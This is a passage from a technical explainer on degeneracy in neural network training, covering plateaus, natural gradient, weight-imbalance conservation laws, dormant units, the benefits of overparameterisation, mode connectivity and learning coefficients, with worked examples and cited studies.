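Plateaus also occur when a network trains on a fixed set of examples. In *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik studied this case for very large networks of the same type. They found that the units specialise only if the training set exceeds a critical size, so with too few examples, longer training does not make them specialise. Their equilibrium theory also matches the plateaus in simulated training.

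Random noise in training can shorten a plateau or lengthen it. In a network with two hidden units, *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (2020) reports a strong plateau that appears only with noise, because the noise synchronizes the two units. It also finds that escape from the plateau is fastest at one particular noise level.

Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) reviewed how singularities bend the path of learning and slow it down. Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari, in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, analysed the case where the true network has a redundant unit, so training has to finish in the slow region. Nearly all of this work concerns small networks with one hidden layer. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) still describes the causes of plateaus in general as unclear, so a flat stretch in a large model's learning curve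 is not, on its own, evidence of duplicated units.

### What natural gradient changes

Ordinary gradient descent measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move, while natural gradient descent, which Amari introduced, measures it by how much the network's output distribution changes. Natural gradient descent replaces the gradient ∇L with F⁻¹∇L, where F is the Fisher matrix.

The one-unit network shows the difference. Scale the inputs so that the loss is ½(wq − 1)² and F has rows (q², wq) and (wq, w²). Under ordinary gradient descent with very small steps, the product wq changes at the rate

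(1 − wq)·(w² + q²).

Near w = q = 0, where the two valleys in the earlier example cross, the second factor is tiny. wq takes 4.6 units of time to reach ½ when training starts from w = q = 0.01, and 13.8 when it starts from w = q = 10⁻⁶.

F has no inverse here, but one can use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts it only in directions where it is not zero. The rate then becomes simply 1 − wq, and the product reaches ½ in about 0.7 units of time from either start. The speed no longer depends on where the network is on its fibre. (At w = q = 0 exactly, the gradient is zero and natural gradient does not move either.)

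In practice steps are finite, and near a singularity the natural gradient becomes very large. From w = q = 0.01, a step with learning rate 0.1 should bring wq to about 0.1, but it sets both weights to about 5 and their product to 25. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number to the diagonal of F before inverting it. With 0.01 added, wq initially grows about 100 times as fast as under ordinary gradient descent, and the same step raises each weight only to about 0.11. ReLU networks always need damping or a pseudo-inverse, because rescaling makes their Fisher matrix singular everywhere.

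*On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* suggests that natural gradient may avoid the saddle caused by interchangeable units, and cites work by Rattray and Saad in which the method learned efficiently. The main obstacle is the size of the Fisher matrix, which has 79,510² entries, or about 6.3 billion, for the digit classifier. Practical methods for large networks therefore use approximations.

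### Imbalance between incoming and outgoing weights

Rescaling a unit leaves the function alone but changes how training proceeds from there. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, makes this precise. Since rescaling never alters the loss, the identity derived earlier also holds for its gradient:

w·∂L/∂w + b·∂L/∂b − q·∂L/∂q = 0.

Under gradient flow each parameter changes at minus its own derivative. The rate of change of |q|² − |w|² − b² is therefore

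−2(q·∂L/∂q − w·∂L/∂w − b·∂L/∂b) = 0.

For each ReLU unit, |q|² − |w|² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training, whatever the data, the loss or the depth of the network. It measures the imbalance between the unit's outgoing weights q and its incoming weights w and bias b.

The starting point determines where on the fibre training ends. With the loss (qw − 1)², training from q = w = 0.1 leads to (1, 1), while training from q = 10, w = 0 leads to a point very close to (10, 0.1). The largest curvature of the loss is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the step size is below 2 divided by this curvature, which is 0.5 at the first point and about 0.01 at the second.

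Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is stable near (1, 1). But with the same step size, starting from q = 10 and w = 0.11, where qw is too large by 0.1, the error becomes −1.9 after one step and about 36 after two.

Imbalance can also prevent training from reaching a solution. If all inputs are positive and the target is −ReLU(x), a solution requires qw = −1 with w positive. Starting from q = 1 and w = 2, the imbalance is −3. The outgoing weight q falls through zero and training succeeds, at about q = −0.55 and w = 1.82. Starting from q = 2 and w = 1, the network initially computes the same function, but the imbalance is +3. q² therefore cannot drop below 3, so q cannot change sign. The unit dies when w falls to zero, because it is then switched off on every input.

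Such large imbalances are unusual at the start of training. In the digit classifier with He initialisation, the squared length of a hidden unit's incoming weights is about 2 and that of its ten outgoing weights is about 0.2, so the imbalance is around −1.8. Several parts of real training also break the conservation law. Weight decay applied to all the parameters shrinks the imbalance exponentially. Finite steps also change it, by the square of the step size times the difference between the squared gradients. In the one-unit example, this reduces the imbalance if the steps are small enough for stable training. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so the law does not apply to it.

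Some of the hidden symmetries described earlier have conservation laws of their own. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that always-on units do. For any two such units i and j in a layer, gradient flow conserves

qᵢ·qⱼ − wᵢ·wⱼ − bᵢbⱼ

for as long as both stay on for every input. With i = j this is the rescaling law again. Ten always-on units therefore have 55 conserved quantities, of which 45 are additional.

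Shifting a hidden fold by t, which lowers each second-layer bias by t times the connecting weight p, is also a continuous symmetry, but it gives no such conservation law. A conserved quantity would need a derivative of −p with respect to that bias, so it would have to depend on p. The shift leaves p unchanged, however, so the quantity's derivative with respect to p would have to be zero, and no function meets both conditions. Discrete symmetries, such as swapping two units or turning a unit round, do not give conserved quantities in this way either, though the swap symmetry explains why two identical units stay identical.

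### Why long training can make networks worse at learning

Dead units accumulate when the task keeps changing. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn Atari games by trial and error. They divided each unit's average absolute output by the average for its layer, and called the unit dormant if the result was at or below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, a dormant ReLU unit is a dead one.

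The share of dormant units rose during training, and units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant. To test whether changing targets caused the rise, Sokar and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. Dormancy increased when they kept reshuffling the labels, but not when the labels stayed fixed.

They then reset dormant units at regular intervals, giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. This reduced dormancy and improved the agents' scores, particularly when the agents made many updates for each step of play. Resetting a fully dead unit leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the gradient, because the unit now switches on for some inputs and its outgoing weights can start to change. The parameters before and after the reset lie on the same fibre and include a redundant unit, but that unit can train only after the reset,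 so the amount of redundancy is a poor guide to whether training will stall.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested ordinary supervised learning over thousands of tasks. In one experiment, each task was to tell apart two classes of ImageNet photographs, and the network kept its hidden weights from one task to the next. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average. According to an earlier preprint of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves.

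As the networks deteriorated, more of their units died, their weights grew, and their units' outputs became more alike. Continually reinitialising a small fraction of the least-used units prevented the decline. Weight decay also reduced it, which suggests that dead units are not the whole explanation, since weight decay does not directly revive them.

Other experiments support that caution. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found that networks often lose the ability to learn even when few of their units are stuck in a flat part of the activation function. They connect this to changes in the curvature of the loss landscape. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues present a single theory of two traps that gradient descent cannot escape unaided, one made of frozen units, such as dead ones, and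 the other of duplicated units. They also argue that simpler internal representations, which may help on a fixed task, can make a network more likely to fall into these traps when the task changes.

### Removing degeneracy on purpose

If degeneracy slows training, removing it should help. The difficulty is to remove it without changing anything else.

Orhan and Pitkow (2018), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, propose that skip connections work partly because they remove these degeneracies. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes h + ReLU(Wh + b). If two units have the same incoming weights, their outputs still differ, because each adds a different component of h. If a unit is dead, its component of h still passes through, though the unit's own incoming weights get no gradient. Orhan and Pitkow found that very deep networks trained better with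 these connections.

Skip connections also give gradients a shorter route through the network and change the functions it can compute, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of degeneracy. Orhan and Pitkow came closer with an experiment on networks without skip connections. They pulled each unit's bias towards its own random value, which makes the units differ without adding a shortcut, and this improved training too. But many current networks, including transformers, place a whole hidden layer inside each skip connection. The units of that layer can still be swapped, duplicated or dead, so skip connections do not remove those degeneracies.

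Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, modified networks to remove symmetries. One method holds some of each unit's weights constant during training, in a different pattern for each unit. Another uses an activation function that treats the units differently. Separately trained copies of these networks could be joined by a straight line of low loss without first being aligned, and Bayesian versions trained faster and more effectively. Both methods also change the set of functions the network can compute, and the first reduces the number of trainable weights. The straight-line result concerns how solutions are arranged, so it is not evidence about the speed of ordinary training.

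*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) changes weight decay rather than the architecture. Ordinary weight decay pulls all parameters towards zero, where every unit is dead and a duplicate of the others. The paper's method instead pulls the parameters towards a fixed random point, with slightly different strengths for different parameters. The network can still compute exactly the same functions, but the training loss plus this penalty no longer favours settings in which units vanish or coincide.

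The method helped in problems where training otherwise tends to collapse into such settings. It changes less than the other interventions, but it still replaces one form of weight decay with another, which can affect the final solution for reasons unrelated to symmetry. It does not change the loss itself, so without weight decay it would only change the starting point.

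## How can surplus parameters make training easier?

Wider networks usually reach a low training loss more easily than narrow ones, even though spare units create saddles and plateaus. This has two explanations, one for each meaning of "overparameterised". If a network has more parameters than training examples, any error can produce a usable gradient. Training is also less likely to end at a bad minimum when the network has more units than the target needs.

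### More parameters than examples

Suppose a network has P parameters and n training examples with one output each. Let r be the list of n errors, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and let the loss L be half the sum of their squares. Let J be the n × P matrix of derivatives, with one row for each training output and one column for each parameter. The chain rule gives

∇L = Jᵀr.

If J has rank n, its rows are linearly independent, so Jᵀr is zero only when every error is zero. A point where J has rank n therefore cannot be a saddle or a bad local minimum.

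The gradient could still be tiny, so we also need a lower bound on its size. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix JJᵀ, which is positive exactly when J has rank n. Then

|∇L|² = rᵀJJᵀr ≥ μ|r|² = 2μL.

This is a form of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate |∇L|², so if μ never drops below a positive value μ₀, the loss at time t is at most L(0)·e^(−2μ₀t). The parameters travel a total distance of at most √(2L(0)/μ₀), so the bound on μ only has to hold within that distance of their starting point. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) prove similar results for ordinary and stochastic gradient descent in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*.

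The other P − n directions are harmless because moving along them leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order, and the gradient, a combination of the rows of J, has no component in them. On the training inputs, the Fisher matrix is JᵀJ/n. Its non-zero eigenvalues are those of JJᵀ divided by n. Its other P − n eigenvalues are zero, which makes the matrix singular but does not affect the inequality.

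The one-unit network with loss ½(wq − 1)² has one training example, so JJᵀ is the single number w² + q². It equals 2 at the solution (1, 1) but only 0.0002 at w = q = 0.01, which is why training from there was so slow. At the origin it is zero, so training cannot start.

The loss is not convex, even close to its minima. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but halfway between them wq is about 1.56, so the loss is positive. The loss also rises above zero between any two points on the curve of solutions, however close they are. Liu and colleagues use the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality because it does not require convexity.

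They also give a counting argument for why J should usually have rank n. In a P-dimensional parameter space, the settings with lower rank should form a set of dimension only n − 1. For the one-unit network this set is a single point, the origin. Dead ReLU units are an exception. If the network is q·ReLU(x − s) and the only training example is at x = 2, J is zero on the entire half of the parameter plane where s exceeds 2.

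*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) divides parameter space into regions within which each training example activates a fixed set of units. For n training examples with one input variable, a width of order n·log n is enough for most regions to contain a global minimum. With many input variables, the paper predicts that a width proportional to n leaves bad critical points in only a very small fraction of regions. Training does not pick regions at random, however, so these fractions don't measure how often it succeeds.

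### Why the proofs need very wide networks

J may have rank n at the start of training and lose it later, but Liu and colleagues show that this doesn't happen in sufficiently wide networks. In a layer of m units with the usual scaling, many weights help correct an error, so each needs to move by only about 1/√m, or a hundredth for 10,000 units. J therefore hardly changes, and μ stays close to its initial value, which earlier work had shown to be positive.

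A network whose weights barely change during training behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. If the hidden units learn to respond to new patterns, the proof no longer applies, but training may still succeed.

The argument also works only if P is at least n. Large language models usually have fewer parameters than training targets, so J cannot have rank n and μ is zero everywhere. Liu and colleagues conjecture that many large systems still behave as if they were overparameterised until training stops. They propose a weaker version of the inequality that only has to hold while the loss is above some threshold.

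### Spare units and bad minima

Spare units help even when the data are unlimited, a case the rank argument cannot cover. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained ReLU student networks to match ReLU teacher networks. The units had no biases, all outgoing weights were 1, and the teacher's weight vectors were perpendicular unit vectors. They used an exact formula for the average loss over Gaussian inputs, so too little data could not cause a failure.

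The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended at a bad local minimum. They tested students with up to 20 units.

| Teacher units | Student of the same width | One spare unit | Two spare units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 13 | 73.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

A computer-assisted proof confirmed that these runs had stopped next to true local minima and were not just training slowly. In the smallest example, the student and teacher networks have six units each. Five student units nearly match five teacher units, but the sixth points partly away from the sixth teacher unit. The other five student units lean towards that teacher unit, which compensates for the mismatch and keeps the sixth student unit from turning round.

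A spare unit can lower the loss at a critical point where the error is not zero. Let r(x) be the student's output minus the teacher's. At a critical point, the average of r(x) times any student unit's output is zero, since otherwise lengthening or shortening that unit's weight vector would lower the loss. The average of r(x)² therefore equals minus the sum, over the teacher's units, of the average of r(x) times the unit's output. If the error is not zero, this average must be negative for at least one teacher unit, and adding a small copy of that unit to the student lowers the loss.

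So no student unit can be zero at a bad minimum in this setting. A unit that is dead on all the data would not help, but a unit with non-zero weights is never dead here, because there are no biases and the inputs are Gaussian. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) prove that adding a single unit turns a bad minimum into a saddle, under technical conditions that they checked empirically.

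Bad minima that use every unit can still exist. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) trained student networks to match a 17-unit teacher, using 10,000 random starts for each student width. Students with 17, 18 and 19 units reached zero loss in 13.1%, 59.3% and 99.6% of runs, respectively. With one spare unit, no run ended at a minimum with exactly one reversed unit, but 22% ended at minima with two, three or four. Huang and colleagues found that these surviving minima are new arrangements, rather than a smaller network's minima with an unused unit added.

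The exact rates depend on the procedure. A separate comparison of optimisers in the same paper gives a rate of 77.5% for plain gradient descent with 19 units, whereas Safran and Shamir found no failures in 1,000 runs at these widths. In both papers, a single spare unit makes a large difference.

A very small surplus is not always enough. Şimşek and colleagues trained student networks from 50 random starts to match a teacher network with four hidden units. Students with five hidden units reached a global minimum in only some runs, while students with 45 did so consistently. With three hidden layers, slightly oversized students typically failed, and very wide ones again succeeded.

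### Do solutions outnumber saddles?

Şimşek and colleagues suggest that this happens because solutions outnumber saddles in very wide networks. In the earlier example, where the target needs 100 units, each critical point of a 99-unit network reappears in more sets than the solutions form when the wide network has 101 units, but the solutions form far more sets when it has 1,000. Depth widens the gap in both cases, because the ratio between the two counts is squared in a network with two such hidden layers.

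This explanation is incomplete, because the count includes only critical points that come from smaller networks, and the number of sets is a poor guide to how many starting points lead to each. It also doesn't clearly fit the experiment with the four-unit teacher. For a five-unit student, the formulas give 150 critical sets for each critical point of a three-unit network, against 360 sets of solutions, so solutions may already outnumber these saddles. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* proves that, once a network is wide enough, the probability of starting within a given distance of a global minimum grows with width, which is more relevant to training than the number of sets.

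The same paper shows that splitting a unit into copies can even out the curvature of the loss. Suppose the curvature at a solution is 16 for a unit's incoming weight and 1 for its outgoing weight, with no interaction between the two. If four copies replace the unit, each with the same incoming weight and a quarter of the outgoing weight, both non-zero curvatures become 4. Gradient descent can then use a step size four times larger without becoming unstable. In the paper's experiments, wider networks had smaller maximum curvatures and converged faster. The paper proves that better-conditioned solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

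### When extra width does not help

Some targets have bad minima at every width. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU units for which a student of any width from three upwards has a bad minimum. They also prove that, with two inputs, the student's units at a critical point with positive outgoing weights have at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. With a three-unit teacher, a 1,000-unit student at such a point would have at most six distinct directions, and the rest of its units would be duplicates up to scale.

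Changing the architecture can remove these minima. Because ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, a ReLU network is the sum of a network of absolute values and a linear function, and the same weights control both parts. Zimmermann and colleagues add a learned linear connection from the inputs to the output, which can fit the linear part by itself, so the units only have to fit the absolute values. They prove that no bad minima with non-negative outgoing weights remain if the teacher's outgoing weights are positive, its weight vectors lie in a plane and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. The result does not show how often training would have reached the bad minima without this connection.

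Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, find that the difficulty also depends on how similar the directions of the teacher's units are. In almost all their experiments, students did best when these directions were very different and worst when they were similar. They cite earlier work on hard teachers that even students twice as wide rarely match. Some failed students had dead or always-on units, while others had every fold within the data but in the wrong place. Raising the learning rate of the outgoing weights, or lowering that of the biases, made students succeed substantially more often without adding any units.

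Whether spare units help also depends on the activation function. In *On the Impact of Overparameterization* (2023), the units square their inputs, and gradient flow always reaches the lowest loss the student network can achieve, with or without spare units.

Some training runs that look stuck at a minimum are still improving very slowly. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes channels along which two units' incoming weights become equal while their outgoing weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. For example, 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.01) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.01. Larger weights and closer thresholds make the step sharper, but no finite pair makes it perfectly sharp. The paper reports that common training methods often enter these channels in regression problems.

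Spare units can also slow the last stage of training. According to *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023), when a student network learns from a one-unit teacher, its loss eventually falls only as 1/t³ in training time t if the student has two or more ReLU units, but exponentially if it has one. The cubic rate comes from duplicate units. If two student units point at a small angle ε on either side of the target, the loss is roughly proportional to ε³. Its slope is then proportional to ε², so ε shrinks like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³. Each further thousandfold reduction in loss therefore multiplies the total training time by ten.

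### Low-loss paths between trained networks

In 2018, two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, found that separately trained networks are often connected by simple curves along which the loss hardly rises. Later researchers looked for straight paths and measured the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises between the two ends.

A difference in unit order alone can create a barrier between two networks. The network ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(x − t) computes the same function with thresholds (1, 2) and (2, 1). Halfway between these settings, both thresholds are 1.5. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 3, the mean squared error from the original function is about 0.028 at this midpoint and zero at both ends. Swapping the units of one network makes the two settings identical, which removes the barrier.

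In 2022, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that such reorderings account for most of the barriers between separately trained networks. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues tested this in 2023 by reordering one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. *BUMP* (2026) reports that they found pairs with no barrier after this alignment. Their networks were wide, which may partly explain the result. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that, even without reordering, averages of two networks improve steadily with width and eventually match the originals.

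Reordering units is not enough to align transformers, because their attention heads also have continuous symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) learns an alignment over a broader set of symmetries. Its method reduced the barrier to zero for small image transformers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, and outperformed methods that only match units. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) studies layers made of alternative subnetworks called experts. It matches the experts first, then the units within each, and finds low-loss straight paths between fine-tuned models. But Tran and colleagues could not remove the barrier when they retrained whole models on large data sets.

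Gradient descent can fail to reach a solution from a random start even when the solutions are connected. One spare unit is enough to join all the reordered copies of a solution, yet almost half of Safran and Shamir's runs failed when a 20-unit student learned from a 19-unit teacher. Gradient descent can also succeed when the solutions are isolated points, as they are when both networks have six units. Only 0.3% of the runs in that case ended at a bad minimum.

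### Small networks with the right starting weights

A network may need surplus parameters to find good starting weights but not to train from them. In their work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, removed its smallest weights and reset the others to their original starting values. The pruned network often learned as well as the full one. When the remaining weights were given new random starting values instead, the pruned network usually did worse. Şimşek and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training a pruned network from a typical random start can fail to reach a global minimum even when one exists.

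Frankle and Carbin's experiment shows that the extra weights do not have to be present throughout training. It does not show that training a small network from scratch is easy, because they used the trained large network to decide which weights to keep.

One possible reason is that a large network is more likely to start with useful units. In Sandbrink and colleagues' one-unit experiments, success depended strongly on the starting angle between the student's and teacher's weight vectors, and students that began with the wrong sign on their outgoing weight never succeeded. Suppose that each student unit has a one in four chance of starting well enough to learn a given teacher unit, and that all these chances are independent. A four-unit student has about a 22% chance of starting with a suitable unit for each of four teacher units, while a 20-unit student has about a 99% chance. This is only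 a rough illustration, because real units interact during training.

### Spare units or flat directions?

Widening a network adds both units and flat directions, so most of these experiments do not show which of the two helps. Flat directions can also come from units that contribute nothing. All the parameters of a dead unit are free, but the unit receives no gradient and does not help the network fit the data. The symmetry-removal experiments in the previous section kept the number of units the same, but they also changed other aspects of training.

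Huang and colleagues' comparison of optimisers comes closer to separating the effect of extra units from that of extra flat directions. In their basic set-up, every outgoing weight is fixed at 1, so no unit can be rescaled. Training the outgoing weights of a 17-unit student adds 17 parameters and 17 rescaling directions, but no units. The success rate was 13.25% without this change and 13.24% with it. Adding one unit instead raised the rate to 64.2%, even though a spare unit typically adds only one exactly flat direction at a solution, which comes from dividing a unit's length between two copies.

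Extra flat directions therefore made no difference, at least for students as wide as the teacher. With 19 units, training the outgoing weights raised the success rate from 77.5% to 99.5%. But the main experiment reached 99.6% without training them, so the reason for that gap is unclear.

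## How is the amount of degeneracy measured?

Degeneracy can be measured by the volume of parameter settings near a solution that have almost the same loss. Let K(θ) be the excess loss, meaning the expected loss at θ minus the expected loss at the solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near the solution where K is below ε. The more degenerate the solution, the more slowly V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero. Counting flat directions is a cruder measure, because it misses directions along which the loss rises very slowly but isn't exactly flat.

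### Volume and the learning coefficient

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss around the minimum is shaped like a quadratic bowl. K is below ε inside an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2). Making ε 100 times smaller therefore divides the volume by 10^d, a factor of 10 for each parameter. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss contributes no factor, which lowers the exponent by ½.

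Watanabe proved that, under some technical conditions, the volume always has the form

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a rational number, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the same definition to a small ball around one solution, which gives the local learning coefficient. The global coefficient is the smallest of the local values among the best solutions. (It also appears in the formulas for free energy and Bayesian generalisation, which the next section covers.)

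λ has an equivalent definition in terms of information. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe it as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting twice as close to the truth. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, and picking out a region that much smaller takes λ more bits.

The loss x² + y⁴ has its minimum at the origin. For the loss to be below ε, |x| must be below √ε and |y| below ε^(1/4), so the low-loss region lies inside a rectangle of area 4·ε^(3/4). It fills about 87% of the rectangle, so its area is about 3.5·ε^(3/4), and λ is the exponent, 3/4. For the bowl x² + y², the area is πε and λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the two areas are about 0.0035 and 0.00031.

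The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has rank 1 at this minimum. Half the rank is ½, which would be the right exponent if y had no effect on the loss. Functional dimension also misses the effect of y. If the model's two outputs are x and y² and both targets are zero, the squared error is x² + y⁴, but a small change in y from zero has no first-order effect on either output. Both measures would stay the same if the y⁴ term were replaced by y⁶ or removed.

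The multiplicity matters when valleys cross. Take the loss x²y² on the square from −1 to 1, the crossing from the one-unit example. The area where it is below ε is

4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)),

so λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 this is 0.22, whereas a single valley with loss x² has an area of 0.04.

| Loss | Hessian rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
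| x²y² | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The table follows from two rules. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate variables, their exponents add. When it is a product of powers, its exponent is the smallest of the variables' exponents, and m is the number of variables that have that exponent.

Other losses need a change of coordinates that turns them into products. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such coordinates always exist for analytic functions, a result called resolution of singularities. Suppose that in the new coordinates K is a product of powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ), times a factor that is never zero, and that the volume element gains a factor uⱼ^(hⱼ) for each j. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ).

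For x² + y⁴, one can substitute y = u and x = u²v. The loss becomes u⁴(1 + v²), in which the second factor is never zero, and the area element dx dy becomes u² du dv. So h = 2 and 2k = 4, and the formula gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 again. (This substitution misses the points close to the x-axis, but a similar one covers them and gives the same value.)

Finding such coordinates is very hard in general. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that always succeeds for polynomials in two variables. It starts by plotting the exponents of each term. For x² + y⁴ these are the points (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the line between them meets the diagonal at (4/3, 4/3). λ is the reciprocal of 4/3, or 3/4. In the wrong coordinates, this method can give the wrong λ. For (x + y)² it gives 1,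 although the low-loss region is a strip and λ is ½. The algorithm finds the substitution that corrects this error.

λ is always at least half the rank of the Hessian, as Bushnaq and colleagues note. If the solutions near a point form a smooth set, λ is also at most half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the set, because the loss rises at most as fast as the square of the distance from the set. For the loss x² + y⁴, these bounds are ½ and 1.

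### What a spare unit contributes

A small ReLU network shows how much these measures can disagree. Let x be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let the target be ReLU(x), and let the network have two hidden units:

f(x) = c + q₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + q₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The network has two units and seven parameters. A regular model with seven parameters would have an exponent of 3.5. One unit is enough to represent the target, so the network's exponent depends on what the other unit does.

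We can describe a unit with positive w by its slope a = qw and its threshold s = −b/w, so that its output is a·ReLU(x − s). Changing the third number, w, while a and s stay fixed only rescales the unit's parameters and doesn't affect its output. The change of coordinates from (q, w, b) to (a, s, w) is smooth and invertible as long as w isn't zero, so it doesn't change the exponent.

If the spare unit is dead, its three parameters can vary freely as long as it stays off. The other unit must have slope 1 and threshold 0, and c must be 0. An error of size δ in any of these three values changes the output by about δ over a large part of the range, which raises the loss by about δ². The three errors affect the output in different ways, so they can't cancel. To keep the loss below ε, each error must therefore be within about √ε, so the volume is proportional to (√ε)³ and λ = 3/2.

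**The spare unit duplicates the first.** Both thresholds are at 0 and the slopes a₁ and a₂ add up to 1. To the right of both thresholds the output is

(a₁ + a₂)x − (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂) + c,

and to the left of both it is c. This gives three conditions, each of which must hold to within about √ε: a₁ + a₂ = 1, a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = 0 and c = 0.

The remaining quantity is the gap between the thresholds, t = s₁ − s₂. If the three conditions hold, the output is wrong only between the thresholds, over a width |t| and by an amount of order |t|, so the mean squared error grows as |t|³, as described earlier for duplicates. When both slopes are positive, it is exactly a₁²a₂²|t|³/6. Keeping the error below ε therefore only requires the gap to be within about ε^(1/3).

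The remaining three directions are free. One changes how the two units share the slope, and the other two come from rescaling. Together with the three conditions and the gap, they account for all seven parameters. The volume is proportional to (√ε)³·ε^(1/3), so λ = 3/2 + 1/3 = 11/6.

**The spare unit is live but has zero outgoing weight.** Suppose it folds somewhere between −1 and 1, but not at 0. Besides the three conditions on the first unit and c, q₂ must be close to zero, because small changes to the first unit and c cannot reproduce a fold in a different place. That makes four conditions, each of which must hold to within about √ε, so λ = 2. The free directions are w₂, b₂ and the first unit's rescaling.

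**The spare unit is always on.** It adds a straight line, q₂w₂x + q₂b₂. Four quantities must be correct: the slope and threshold of the first unit, the slope of the line, and the total constant q₂b₂ + c. This again gives λ = 2. The free directions are the two rescalings and changes to q₂b₂ and c that keep their sum fixed. The count is the same if the first unit is active on the other side of its threshold and the always-on unit supplies the missing slope.

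| Spare unit | Hessian rank | Dimension of the fibre | λ | Volume falls, for ε 100 times smaller, by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 3 | 4 | 3/2 | 1,000 |
| Duplicate | 3 | 3 | 11/6 | about 4,600 |
| Live, zero outgoing weight | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Always on | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10,000 |

A regular model with seven parameters would lose a factor of ten million. The duplicate has the same Hessian rank as the dead unit and the same fibre dimension as the last two arrangements, but its exponent lies between theirs.

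The dead arrangement has the most volume once ε is small enough. At least one unit has to produce the fold at 0. Whatever the other unit's three parameters are, the slope, threshold and height set by the unit producing the fold and c must still be correct to within about √ε. The volume therefore can't shrink more slowly than ε^(3/2), so the global learning coefficient is 3/2, with multiplicity 1.

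Whether duplicates or live units with zero outgoing weight take up more volume depends on the number of inputs. With D inputs spread in all directions and a single output, a unit's boundary has D parameters instead of one threshold, so by the same reasoning a duplicate adds D/3 to λ. A live unit with zero outgoing weight still adds only ½. Duplicates therefore take up more volume than these units with one input, but less with two or more. With 784 inputs, a duplicate adds about 261. A dead unit adds nothing, however many inputs there are.

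The cubic growth also shows that the standard theory doesn't cover ReLU networks. Lau and colleagues explain that its theorems assume the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the parameters, which a ReLU threshold prevents. An analytic loss in one variable can't rise from its minimum as |t|³, because its leading power must be even. The calculation above avoids the problem by working out the volume directly, which nobody can do by hand for a large network.

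### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

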